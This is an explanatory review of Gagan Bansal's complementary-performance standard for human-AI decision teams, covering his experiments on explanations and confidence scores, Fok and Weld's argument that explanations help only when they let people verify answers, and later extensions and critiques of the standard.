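# Gagan Bansal's standard for human-AI teams, its influence and its critics

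## What Bansal proposed and what the 2021 experiment found

A person and an AI system that make decisions together achieve complementary performance when their joint decisions are better than those either would make alone. The computer scientist Gagan Bansal and seven co-authors proposed this standard in 2021 as the goal for AI systems that explain their advice, and many later studies of AI advice have adopted it.

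Bansal finished his doctorate under Daniel Weld at the University of Washington in 2021 and joined Microsoft Research in January 2022. Since then he has worked mostly on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Microsoft Research names him as a technical lead of AutoGen, an open-source framework for building them. He became a principal researcher in November 2025, and his lab moved into Microsoft AI in September 2026, according to a notice on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page.

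### The standard

A "human-AI team" here means only an AI that recommends an answer in a case and a person who sees the recommendation and then makes the final decision. For example, a doctor might consult a classifier that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, then decide who gets a place on a costly outpatient programme.

The AI can attach a confidence score and an explanation to its recommendation. The confidence score is the AI's stated probability that the recommendation is right. An explanation here is anything that justifies that single recommendation, such as highlighted words in a text or a sentence or two of reasoning. The hope is that people will notice when an explanation makes no sense and overrule the AI. The danger is over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's recommendation when it is wrong.

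With E for the rate of wrong decisions, complementary performance means

$$E_{\text{team}} < \min(E_{\text{human}},\ E_{\text{AI}})$$

Bansal's dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), represents the same condition as a "complementary zone" of accuracies between the better partner's score and 1. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) states it in payoffs, so it also covers tasks where some mistakes are worse than others. In this version, the team must get a higher payoff than it would by always following whichever partner is better on average. Other papers call the condition complementarity, complementary team performance (CTP) or synergy.

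Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, the AI 90% and the two together 88%. The team has improved on the person, which researchers call augmentation, but it falls short of complementary performance because the AI is more accurate alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) justify requiring complementary performance by asking what a rational developer would do. If the AI decides better alone, adding a person makes decisions less accurate, so the developer needs another reason to keep a person involved, such as law or accountability. Bansal and colleagues accept that such reasons exist, and their examples include bail decisions and medical care.

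### What came before

The idea that a human-AI team could outperform both of its members predates 2021. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had already written in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) that imperfect advice can produce teams better than either partner, and the dissertation cites work on the idea going back to 2011. In 2019, Bansal was interested in the knowledge such a team would need. A person who knows where the AI tends to go wrong can overrule it there and trust it elsewhere. He and his co-authors called the line between an AI's successes and failures its error boundary, and the person's understanding of that line a mental model.

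They used a game to study how people learn an error boundary. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, watched objects pass along a production line and had to say which were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Accepting it earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if Marvin was wrong, while pressing a "compute" button earned and lost nothing. With those payoffs, accepting made money on average only when Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The workers could not judge the objects unaided, so the only skill involved was learning when Marvin failed.

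People did learn if the failures followed a simple rule (small circles, for example). Scores fell when the rule grew more complicated. When Marvin sometimes made mistakes on both sides of the rule, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50% and barely improved with practice. Two AIs of equal accuracy could therefore produce teams of quite different quality. Bansal and his colleagues showed in a companion paper that year, also included in the dissertation, that an update can raise an AI's accuracy and still hurt the team by introducing errors in cases where people had learned to trust it.

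Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, turned the point into mathematics. In their model a person sees the AI's confidence score *p* and either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, solving costs λ in effort, and the person solves a fraction *a* of cases correctly. Accepting is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)β on average, and solving is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. A rational person accepts when

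$$p \ \ge\ a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

Below that threshold the person ignores the AI's advice, so its accuracy doesn't matter. It can make sense to give up some accuracy there in exchange for more above the threshold. Bansal and his colleagues tried this with simulated users. A simple classifier that predicted deaths among hospital patients lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the team's expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But utility scored on the actual outcomes fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

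None of this work had examined whether explanations help a human-AI team outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. The 2021 paper made this the test of an explanation. Bansal and his coauthors first applied the test to published studies, then designed an experiment in which a team had a fair chance of passing it.

### The complaint about earlier studies

The published record looked like good news for explanations. On task after task, people who saw explained advice decided better than people working alone. Bansal and colleagues set the AI's own score beside the other two. They listed eight studies and found complementary performance in none of them. Four of the rows:

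| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive hotel reviews | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition prediction | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices | Average error (lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

Where a study offered several comparisons, the authors chose the one in which the person and the AI were closest in performance, so the selection did not exaggerate the gap. They noted one possible exception outside the table, a 2005 study of book recommendations. That study probably reached complementary performance, but it did not check whether something simpler than an explanation, such as the book's title, would have worked as well.

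*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the study in the first row. Workers read real hotel reviews and fake ones that other workers had been paid to write, and had to tell them apart. Alone, they did about as well as chance. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's prediction, without showing the prediction itself, helped slightly. Showing the prediction raised accuracy by about 21% in relative terms, and showing it with a statement that the AI was 87% accurate raised accuracy by about 46%.

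That last gain is the rise from 51.1% to 74.6%. So the row seems to record the effect of a verdict plus an accuracy claim, with no explanation involved, although Lai and Tan found that explanations shown with the verdict had a similar effect. The criticism still holds after this correction, because a worker who simply copied the AI would have beaten the team by twelve points. But Lai and Tan wanted to raise human accuracy while leaving the decision with people, not to beat the AI. They thought full automation was undesirable in tasks like this one on legal and ethical grounds.

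Bansal and colleagues guessed at two reasons why teams kept falling short. In most of these tasks, the AI was so much better than the people that they had few mistakes to catch. The studies may also have given participants too little incentive or information to do anything more sophisticated than always trust the AI or never trust it.

### The experiment

Bansal and his colleagues dealt with the first problem by choosing which questions to use. They set three tasks: judging whether a beer review was positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice logic questions like those in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained further for each task. In pilots, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on LSAT questions. For each review task, the researchers picked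 50 reviews on which the AI scored 84%. It scored 65% on the 20 LSAT questions they used.

They recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers: 566 for beer, 552 for books and 508 for the LSAT. Each condition ended up with about 100 people. (The LSAT figures do not quite add up. The paper puts the share of the 508 who passed screening and finished at 35%, or about 178 people, which is too few for five conditions of 100. Probably 508 is closer to the number who finished.)

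One group in each task worked alone. A second saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence score and nothing else, a tougher baseline than the bare recommendation. The others saw the confidence score and an explanation, which came in one of these designs:

- Explain-Top-1 argued only for the AI's answer, for instance by highlighting the words that counted most towards "positive".
- Explain-Top-2 also argued for the runner-up, in a second colour.
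- Adaptive explanations, the authors' own invention, switched between the two, adding the case for the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low.

The experiment used LIME, an established method, to select which words to highlight in the reviews. Another group saw adaptive explanations with phrases that one author had picked by hand, as an upper limit on quality. No automatic method could generate a usable explanation of an LSAT answer, so an author condensed the arguments in a preparation book to at most two sentences each and wrote matching explanations for the wrong options.

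The bonuses gave people a reason to try to beat the AI. Review workers earned 5 cents for each correct decision, plus 50 cents if they passed 90% accuracy or a dollar if they passed 95%. The AI scored 84%, so workers who always copied it could not earn a bonus. The LSAT bonuses began at 30%, 50% and 85%, so someone who always copied the AI would still have earned the middle one. In all the review conditions, people learned after each answer whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to work out when to trust the AI.

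On beer reviews, accuracy was 0.82 for people alone, 0.84 for the AI alone, and 0.89 for teams shown the AI's confidence scores. In a set of 50 reviews, those teams would get 44 or 45 right and the AI 42. Teams given Explain-Top-1 explanations scored 0.88, which was not significantly different from 0.89 (p = .24). Confidence scores raised people's accuracy by a relative 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT, and explanations brought no significant further gain on either task. Every team condition on every task achieved complementary performance.

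Bansal and his colleagues had predicted that adaptive explanations would do better than the standard kinds, and that hand-picked ones would do better still, but neither prediction held. The hand-picked explanations did not improve participants' decisions, although participants liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores.

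### Why explanations added nothing

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw Explain-Top-1 did better than the confidence-score group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. The AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, so the drop in accuracy on the wrong ones has to be about five times as large as the rise on the right ones to cancel it. Raymond Fok, a co-author of the 2021 paper, later argued with Weld that explanations have this effect because most of them give people no way to check the answer.

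Book reviews were an exception, with Explain-Top-1 raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed them early and stopped deferring to it. Their survey is consistent with this explanation. Of the book participants whose answers they analysed, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT.

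The adaptive condition can help explain why confidence scores did so well. To build it, the authors split each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence, about 89%. They report that the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews in the upper half (96%) and 18 of the 25 in the lower half (72%), for both beer and books. In each set, seven of the AI's eight errors therefore came with a visible warning in the form of a below-median confidence score.

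A person who noticed this could follow a crude rule of accepting the AI's answer in the upper half and ignoring it in the lower. If they judged the lower half with 82% accuracy, the same as unaided people on beer reviews overall, they would get 24 answers right in the upper half and 20.5 in the lower. That is 44.5 out of 50, or 89%, the same accuracy as the team with confidence scores.

Some of that match must be luck. Reviews that are hard for the AI may well be harder than average for people too, and few participants described using such a rule. Of the 409 written accounts the researchers analysed, 90 mentioned the confidence score and 24 mentioned a cut-off. The paper gives no such counts for the LSAT, where the gain was largest. Among participants who judged beer reviews, the cut-offs averaged 83%, close to the threshold the 2020 formula gives for someone who is right 82% of the time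 and finds the work effortless. The rule also overestimates the gain on book reviews. Using the pilot's figure of 85% accuracy for people working alone, it predicts a relative gain of about 6%, but the actual gain was 2.2%.

Confidence scores can thus explain how the beer team outperformed the AI, but not why explanations added nothing further. The team still missed five or six reviews in 50, so there was room for improvement. Exposing the AI's one high-confidence error could have added two percentage points at most, but an explanation that helped people judge the 25 doubtful reviews could have added considerably more. The scores were also unusually good. RoBERTa's raw confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, and the researchers had corrected it using separate data before showing it to anyone.

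### How far the result reaches

The participants were crowd workers doing tasks that need little training. Bansal and colleagues concede that the findings may not apply to experts in high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis, and that expertise may change how useful an explanation is. They also kept only unambiguous reviews, reasoning that accuracy means nothing when the correct answer is in dispute. That is fair, but many of the decisions people most want help with have disputed answers.

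The design choice that matters most for interpreting the result is matching the AI's accuracy to people's. Bansal and his co-authors defend it as the most favourable condition for a team, because explanations that cannot help equally accurate partners are less likely to help when one is far more accurate. This defends the negative finding about explanations well, but it does much less to support the positive finding about teams. Every team achieved complementary performance on questions selected to make it achievable, so the experiment can't show how often that happens on unselected questions. Equal accuracy is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a team to gain much from working together. Bansal and his co-authors point out that a much weaker partner can still help if its errors are independent of the stronger one's, and in their book-review task, near-equals gained little because people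 seldom struggled where the AI succeeded.

The interface may also have made the explanations less useful. Participants saw the AI's answer before forming their own, and in the review tasks the highlights lay directly over the text, which the authors admit made independent reading almost impossible. They suggest showing the advice only after participants give a first answer, though this would take more time. The highlights may have helped participants work faster, which the authors did not set out to measure. Among participants who mentioned using explanations, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said they had used them to read faster.

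## Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they let people check the answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a general reason why explanations rarely improve decisions. Both co-authored the 2021 paper and thank Bansal for early discussions, so the argument came from within the group that set the standard.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person check whether the AI's recommendation is correct. Checking must also take less effort than solving the problem, or the person might as well ignore the AI. Their claim covers only advice on individual decisions, and they accept that explanations may be useful for other things, such as debugging or auditing a model.

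Much of the research on explanations has aimed at faithfulness, meaning that an explanation accurately reflects how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. An AI could reach an answer one way and justify it another way, and the person would be no worse off if the justification were easy to check. A printout of every weight in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't help someone make a decision.

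In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) hold that faithfulness is necessary in most cases but never enough by itself. This only partly conflicts with Fok and Weld's argument, because it covers any explanation presented as reflecting a model, whatever the explanation's purpose. For a one-off decision, Fok and Weld seem to be right. They allow that faithful explanations may teach people over time what an AI can and can't do, the skill that Bansal's production-line game tested.

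### Hard to solve, easy to check

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze in which the AI is asked whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI just answers "yes", the person can trust it blindly or solve the maze alone. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall.

They compare this with what computer scientists call NP-complete problems, which have solutions that are quick to check but no known quick way of finding them. One such problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The search can take exponentially long, while checking a finished colouring takes one look at each link. (Mazes don't belong to this class, since computers solve them easily. The resemblance lies in the gap between a person's effort to find a route and to check one.)

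Suppose the person can check perfectly, accepts every correct answer and solves the remaining cases alone. If the AI is right a fraction *q* of the time, the person a fraction *a*, and their errors are independent, the team's accuracy is

$$q + (1-q)\,a$$

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%, but together they are right 82% of the time. If checking the AI's answers is easy enough, the partners need not be equally accurate for the team to beat both.

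In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found a similar pattern in groups of people. A group working on mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, provided that member could demonstrate it to the others. On matters of judgement, where nobody can demonstrate an answer, groups have to rely on consensus.

### Einstein's birthplace and the film review

The same style of explanation can help people check an AI's answer on one task but not on another. When asked where Albert Einstein was born, an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives Ulm as his birthplace. A person can check the answer by reading that sentence. When asked whether a film review is positive, the AI answers "yes" and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To find that out, a person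 has to read the rest of the review, which means doing the whole task themselves.

In this kind of failure, which Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong," the AI makes a mistake for a believable reason, so the explanation doesn't expose it. An AI can also be right for the wrong reason. If it diagnoses lung cancer by pointing to a mark outside the lung, it deserves suspicion, but the patient may still have cancer. A doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of the bad explanation may be rejecting a correct answer. A more careful doctor still has to read the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no work.

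Forecasts are even harder to check. Nobody at a bail hearing can verify that a defendant will reoffend, because it hasn't happened yet and depends partly on circumstances that neither the judge nor the AI has information about. Two people with identical records may behave differently, so the judge can check only whether the forecast is a reasonable estimate given the known facts. The same is true of a prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital. If Fok and Weld are right, better explanation methods will do little to improve decisions like these.

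### The table of 29 results

Fok and Weld sorted 29 task results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the answer and whether the team achieved complementary performance.

| Explanation enabled verification? | Complementary performance? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but teams without explanations achieved it too | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The three unclear results include both entries from the 2021 experiment. The five successes are a trivia quiz, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two studies in which people could interact with the AI rather than read a fixed explanation.

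Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations "enable verification", which makes the seemingly perfect pattern less convincing. For example, they put the LSAT explanations in the "no" group, although a logic question has a demonstrable answer and a careful reader can test a two-sentence argument for it. Someone who had to classify that task in advance might well have put it in the "yes" group, and the table would then contain a checkable explanation that added nothing.

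Seventeen of the 21 failures also used feature importance, which shows how much each word or fact counted towards the AI's answer. The table therefore fits both a general law about verification and the narrower finding that feature importance doesn't help. And many of the failures come from studies with the lopsided accuracy that Bansal and his co-authors had complained about. Experiments that change only how easy it is to check an answer are better evidence.

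### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran experiments of this kind. Across five studies, 731 online participants looked for the one true exit among four, with a suggestion from a simulated AI. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved in pilots.

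In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. The other half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The drawn path did not detectably change over-reliance on small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares). On large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced over-reliance by an estimated 1.74 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy on the large mazes also rose.

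Other studies in the series changed the cost of checking and the reward for it:

- Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than a drawn path, and did no better than no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.
- Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze reduced over-reliance among 114 people.

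Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and they check when it is easy or when a mistake would have serious consequences. The written directions show this most clearly. They contain the same route as the drawing and anyone could verify them in principle, but the effort put people off. This fits Fok and Weld's view that verification comes in degrees.

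The study is weaker evidence about complementary performance because it compared advice with and without explanations and had no group working alone. It also excluded answers that are right for the wrong reason, since every correct suggestion came with a valid path and a path through a wall always meant a mistake. In Fok and Weld's yes-or-no version, an invalid path doesn't prove that no valid path exists. To justify a "no", the AI would have to draw something else, such as an unbroken wall between entrance and exit.

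Fok and Weld also considered the harder question of which of three exits has the shortest route from the start. They predicted that showing a path to the AI's chosen exit would not produce complementary performance, because it gives no information about the other two exits, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would. They did not test either prediction. The second looks doubtful even on their own terms, because a person can compare three lines at a glance but can't tell by looking that each is the shortest route to its exit.

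*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a loosely related result. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, the researchers showed people its two candidate answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Showing people alternatives doesn't seem to be enough by itself, although a fair test of the conjecture would also have to give them some way to compare the answers.

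### Questions answered from Wikipedia

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) used factual questions that people had typed into Google. An AI found an answer to each in Wikipedia, and Mechanical Turk workers decided whether to accept or reject it. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 for accepting a wrong one. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly half, and a worker who accepted every answer would score 50%. Each of the seven conditions, five spoken and two on screen, had 75 workers.

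| What the worker got with the answer | Correct decisions, spoken | Correct decisions, on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | not tested |
| Confidence score | 68.1% | not tested |
| Confidence score and a human-written summary of the evidence | 71.3% | not tested |
| Confidence score and one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence score and the whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

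In the cleanest comparison, workers scored 68.1% with a spoken confidence score and 75.6% with a spoken sentence of evidence, whereas in 2021 no explanation had beaten confidence scores. González and colleagues suggest that the evidence told workers something new, while highlights in a review only point to words already in front of them. The effort of using the evidence also mattered. The full passage worked best on screen, but read aloud it took 30 to 40 seconds and did not significantly improve on the confidence score.

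Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two studies whose results fit this account. People answered questions about Wikipedia text in which the AI's answer was highlighted, a task very similar to the Einstein example. The researchers saw no sign of a large effect and stopped early. They now think that even five paragraphs were too easy to skim. They came up with this explanation after the fact, but it is plausible, because a highlight saves little time if the reader can find the answer almost as fast without it.

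Fok and Weld are generous in counting the González study as an example of complementary performance, because it had no group working without the AI and the workers judged answers rather than supplying them. The researchers had also removed questions where the AI was right but its evidence failed to support the answer. So neither of these two experiments showed people explanations that were wrong when the answer was right.

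Workers still accepted plausible mistakes, so people evidently don't always check an answer well even when checking is easy. Those who read the full passage accepted 30% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for those who heard only a confidence score. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the AI named Anthony of Padua and quoted a passage about his birth and religious order that didn't mention adoption. Cases like this made up 60 to 65% of the errors in the explanation conditions. Asked for the number of teams in baseball's National League, the AI answered 30, above a sentence explaining that two leagues of 15 teams make 30. Many people accepted that too, though the sentence contained the correct answer.

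### Help without a proof

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), by Chen, Liao and two colleagues, with Bansal as last author, is harder to fit into the theory. Its 26 participants, mostly highly educated and experienced with machine learning, used either a census profile to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 or an online biography to guess someone's profession. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with an AI that was right on 10 of them.

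Each participant saw which features contributed to the AI's prediction for half of the cases. For the other half, they saw two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. People were right about 71% of the time on both tasks when they saw past cases, compared with 60% or 61% when they worked alone. When they saw the features, they were right 60.6% of the time on incomes and 64.4% on biographies.

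Two past cases can show that the AI has been failing on people like the one being judged, though they can't prove what that person earns. Participants acted on this information. Chen and colleagues' published counts include 23 decisions in which the AI had been wrong about both past cases. It was also wrong about the new case in all 23, and participants ended up with the right answer in 20. They weren't just copying the true answers of the most similar cases, since that would have given only 60 to 63% accuracy.

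Participants also used their own knowledge. One knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn well, and so overruled the AI. Feature-importance explanations seemed to interfere with such intuitions, particularly in the biographies, where words were highlighted in the text itself and some people scanned the colours instead of reading.

Chen and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the improvement from past cases was significant for biographies (p = .04) but only marginal for incomes (p = .07). No group saw the AI's advice without an explanation. A good confidence score might have provided the same warning more simply, as it apparently did for beer reviews in 2021.

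Fok and Weld cite this study as an exception in which errors were glaring enough to signal that the AI was unreliable, but they leave it out of their table. The exception makes their thesis somewhat harder to defend. If noticing that an AI is unreliable counts as verification, the thesis is close to the claim that explanations help when they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Fok and Weld concede that their theory may look self-evident. If it doesn't count, Chen and colleagues have a tentative counterexample. A weaker version of the thesis holds in either case. Explanations help most dependably by making the answer easy to check, but clues about the AI's reliability can sometimes help without such a check.

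### Checking language models

Language models write fluent reasons for almost any answer and can also cite sources. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 compared the two, and most of the results favour sources.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. People relied on the assistant too much when they were shown its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when they were shown only search results and evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. Explanations in that study tended to increase reliance on both, according to the summary in *PaperTrail* (2026). The benefit of sources presumably depends on their quality, and the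 researchers expect no benefit from junk pages or broken links.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which, contrary to the usual pattern, explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with having none. But participants often used the evidence to recognize persuasive but misleading explanations, which is roughly what Fok and Weld would expect.

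Showing people sources also has limits. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document, with or without the help of retrieved passages or a model's explanation. Both aids made checking faster without reducing accuracy overall, but the explanation increased reliance and led people to miss errors. When the answer was a list or a summary, accuracy was somewhat lower with either aid than with the document alone. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since people can confirm a birthplace from one sentence but can't tell from a few passages whether a list is complete.

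Written reasoning can also be checkable when the task is to check the steps themselves. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people looked for errors in a model's solutions to mathematical problems. They caught 73.5% of the errors with ordinary step-by-step text and 85.6% with an interactive graph of the steps. As with the drawn and written maze paths, the format affected how much people caught.

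These experiments support Fok and Weld's mechanism better than their claim about complementary performance, because they mostly measure reliance or error detection rather than comparing the team with each partner working alone. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes some progress on the circularity in the table. It proposes a measure of whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and finds that improving justifications on this measure requires information from outside the model. Researchers could score explanations this way before testing how teams perform with them.

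## How the standard spread and the case against using it alone

A team either passes or fails Bansal's standard. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) kept this test, which they called complementary team performance, and added measures of how much a team could gain over its better member and how much of that gain it achieves.

They explain these with an invented set of 25 decisions. The AI alone gets 13 wrong and the person alone gets 15 wrong, with 5 errors in common. A team that chose the right answer whenever either partner had it would make only those 5 mistakes, 8 fewer than the AI. To fix the last 5, the partners would have to work out answers that neither had found alone. Suppose the actual team makes 9 mistakes. It passes Bansal's test with 4 fewer than the AI, but that is only 31% of the 13 errors it could have eliminated. The 4 is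 also a net figure, because the person corrected 3 of the AI's errors and the pair solved 3 more by working together, but they spoiled 2 answers that the AI had right.

Hemmer and colleagues attribute the potential for such gains to differences in the partners' information and abilities. They tested the effect of information by having 101 people estimate the prices of 15 houses. The AI used facts such as size and location, and was off by $163,080 on average. When the person had the same facts, teams were off by $160,095, which is not significantly better. When the person also saw a photograph of the house, the team's average error fell to $148,009, significantly below the AI's.

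In a test of ability, 144 people classified distorted images with the help of one of two AIs. Both AIs were wrong on about 27% of the images, but the researchers had trained one of them to do well where people struggle. People alone were wrong on about 30%. Teams with the ordinary AI were wrong on 24.7%, and teams with the specially trained one on 14.6%. The researchers chose the 15 images partly so that the two AIs would fail on different ones, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other images. The better teams gained 22 percentage points where the person was right and the AI wrong, but lost 10 elsewhere because they changed more of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones than they found new correct answers.

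Other researchers have applied the standard to work with language models. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) uses it to evaluate people deciding how much stock to order. Everyone received an ordering algorithm's recommendation, and people who also received a language model's advice scored about 10% higher than the better of the people and the model working separately. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adopts the standard for scientific research and distinguishes it from augmentation.

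Many decisions involve more than two parties. A family doctor, a radiologist and an AI may all give an opinion on a scan, and the result can depend on which opinions are combined first. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) extends the standard to such groups by drawing each workflow as a tree in which two opinions merge at every branching point.

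Ferrario also makes the benchmark stricter. Bansal requires a team to beat whichever partner is better overall, whereas Ferrario requires it to beat an imaginary adviser who takes the best member's answer in every case. In the 25-decision example, that means making fewer than 5 mistakes instead of fewer than 13. A person who only chooses between their own answer and the AI's can at best equal this adviser, so Ferrario proves that such teams always fail. Under common ways of scoring, he proves the same for yes-or-no questions whenever the group's final probability lies between its members' probabilities. Neither proof applies to Bansal's standard, which a person can meet by choosing well between the two answers.

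### What a comparison with the AI alone reveals

The standard has also reached research on scalable oversight, which asks how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a language model from 2023. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better to copy it.

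This is the best argument for the standard, and Bansal and colleagues made the same complaint about earlier studies. The standard also gives researchers something definite to measure, because testing for complementary performance requires only the error rates of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Much earlier research was about whether people trusted AI to the right degree, although researchers disagree about what trust in an AI means.

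But a team can meet the standard without showing much skill at supervision. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that some people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. A team can meet the standard this way without anyone detecting a mistake by the model, and the advantage shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions people already know.

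### Four objections

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that the standard is worth keeping but cannot alone be the gold standard for human-AI collaboration.

They first object that the standard has little basis in theory. It can be used to show that a team did better, but not how. Hemmer and colleagues' two sources partly explain this, but Ferrario and colleagues object that the underlying model is too general and leaves out how a person reconciles conflicting answers. As a criticism of Bansal, this seems the weakest of the four, since a test can be sound without a theory of why anyone passes it. It matters more to designers, who learn from a failed test that something went wrong but not what to change.

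A doctor also can't use the standard while deciding about a patient. To apply it, researchers need a record of what the person, the AI and the team each decided, along with the correct answers, which may not be known until months later. Passing therefore shows how the team did on past cases, and the same team might fail after the AI is updated or the kind of patients changes. Bansal's own 2019 work on updates gives reason to worry about this.

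The standard is also relative, so it doesn't measure how good the team is in absolute terms. Suppose a person is right 30% of the time, an AI 35% and the team 40%. The team passes, although it is wrong more often than right. A team that is right 96% of the time fails if its AI alone is right 97% of the time.

An overall pass can also hide harm to a particular group. In this invented example, a team makes decisions about 1,000 people:

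| Correct decisions | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (800 people) | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Group B (200 people) | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Everyone | 71% | 80% | 85% |

A human-AI team can outperform both partners overall even when members of one group would be better off with either partner alone. Applying the standard to each group separately could reveal this, but it would not settle who is accountable for a mistake, which also matters to Ferrario and colleagues.

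Their remaining objection is that a pass reveals neither the size of the gain nor its cost. They propose subtracting the cost:

$$\text{net gain} = \Delta - \lambda c$$

Here Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better partner, *c* is the amount of resources that working together uses, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of resources that an institution considers worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that teamwork prevents 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases and adds two minutes to each case. That is about 3.3 hours of work per mistake prevented. A hospital would accept the arrangement if it were willing to spend up to four hours per mistake prevented, but not if its limit were three.

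Ferrario and colleagues expect hospitals to set λ high because they treat the extra work as expensive. But a hospital where mistakes can kill also has a reason to spend more time preventing each one, which would lower λ.

This last objection applies less to Bansal's wider work than to the 2021 formula, because his 2020 model already counted the person's effort. If researchers state the standard in terms of payoffs and subtract for the time spent, a team whose gain isn't worth the effort no longer passes.

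### When the AI is perfect

If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can meet the standard, because the team would need an error rate below zero. Yet a person who accepts all of the AI's answers will get every case right. The same problem arises if the person never makes a mistake.

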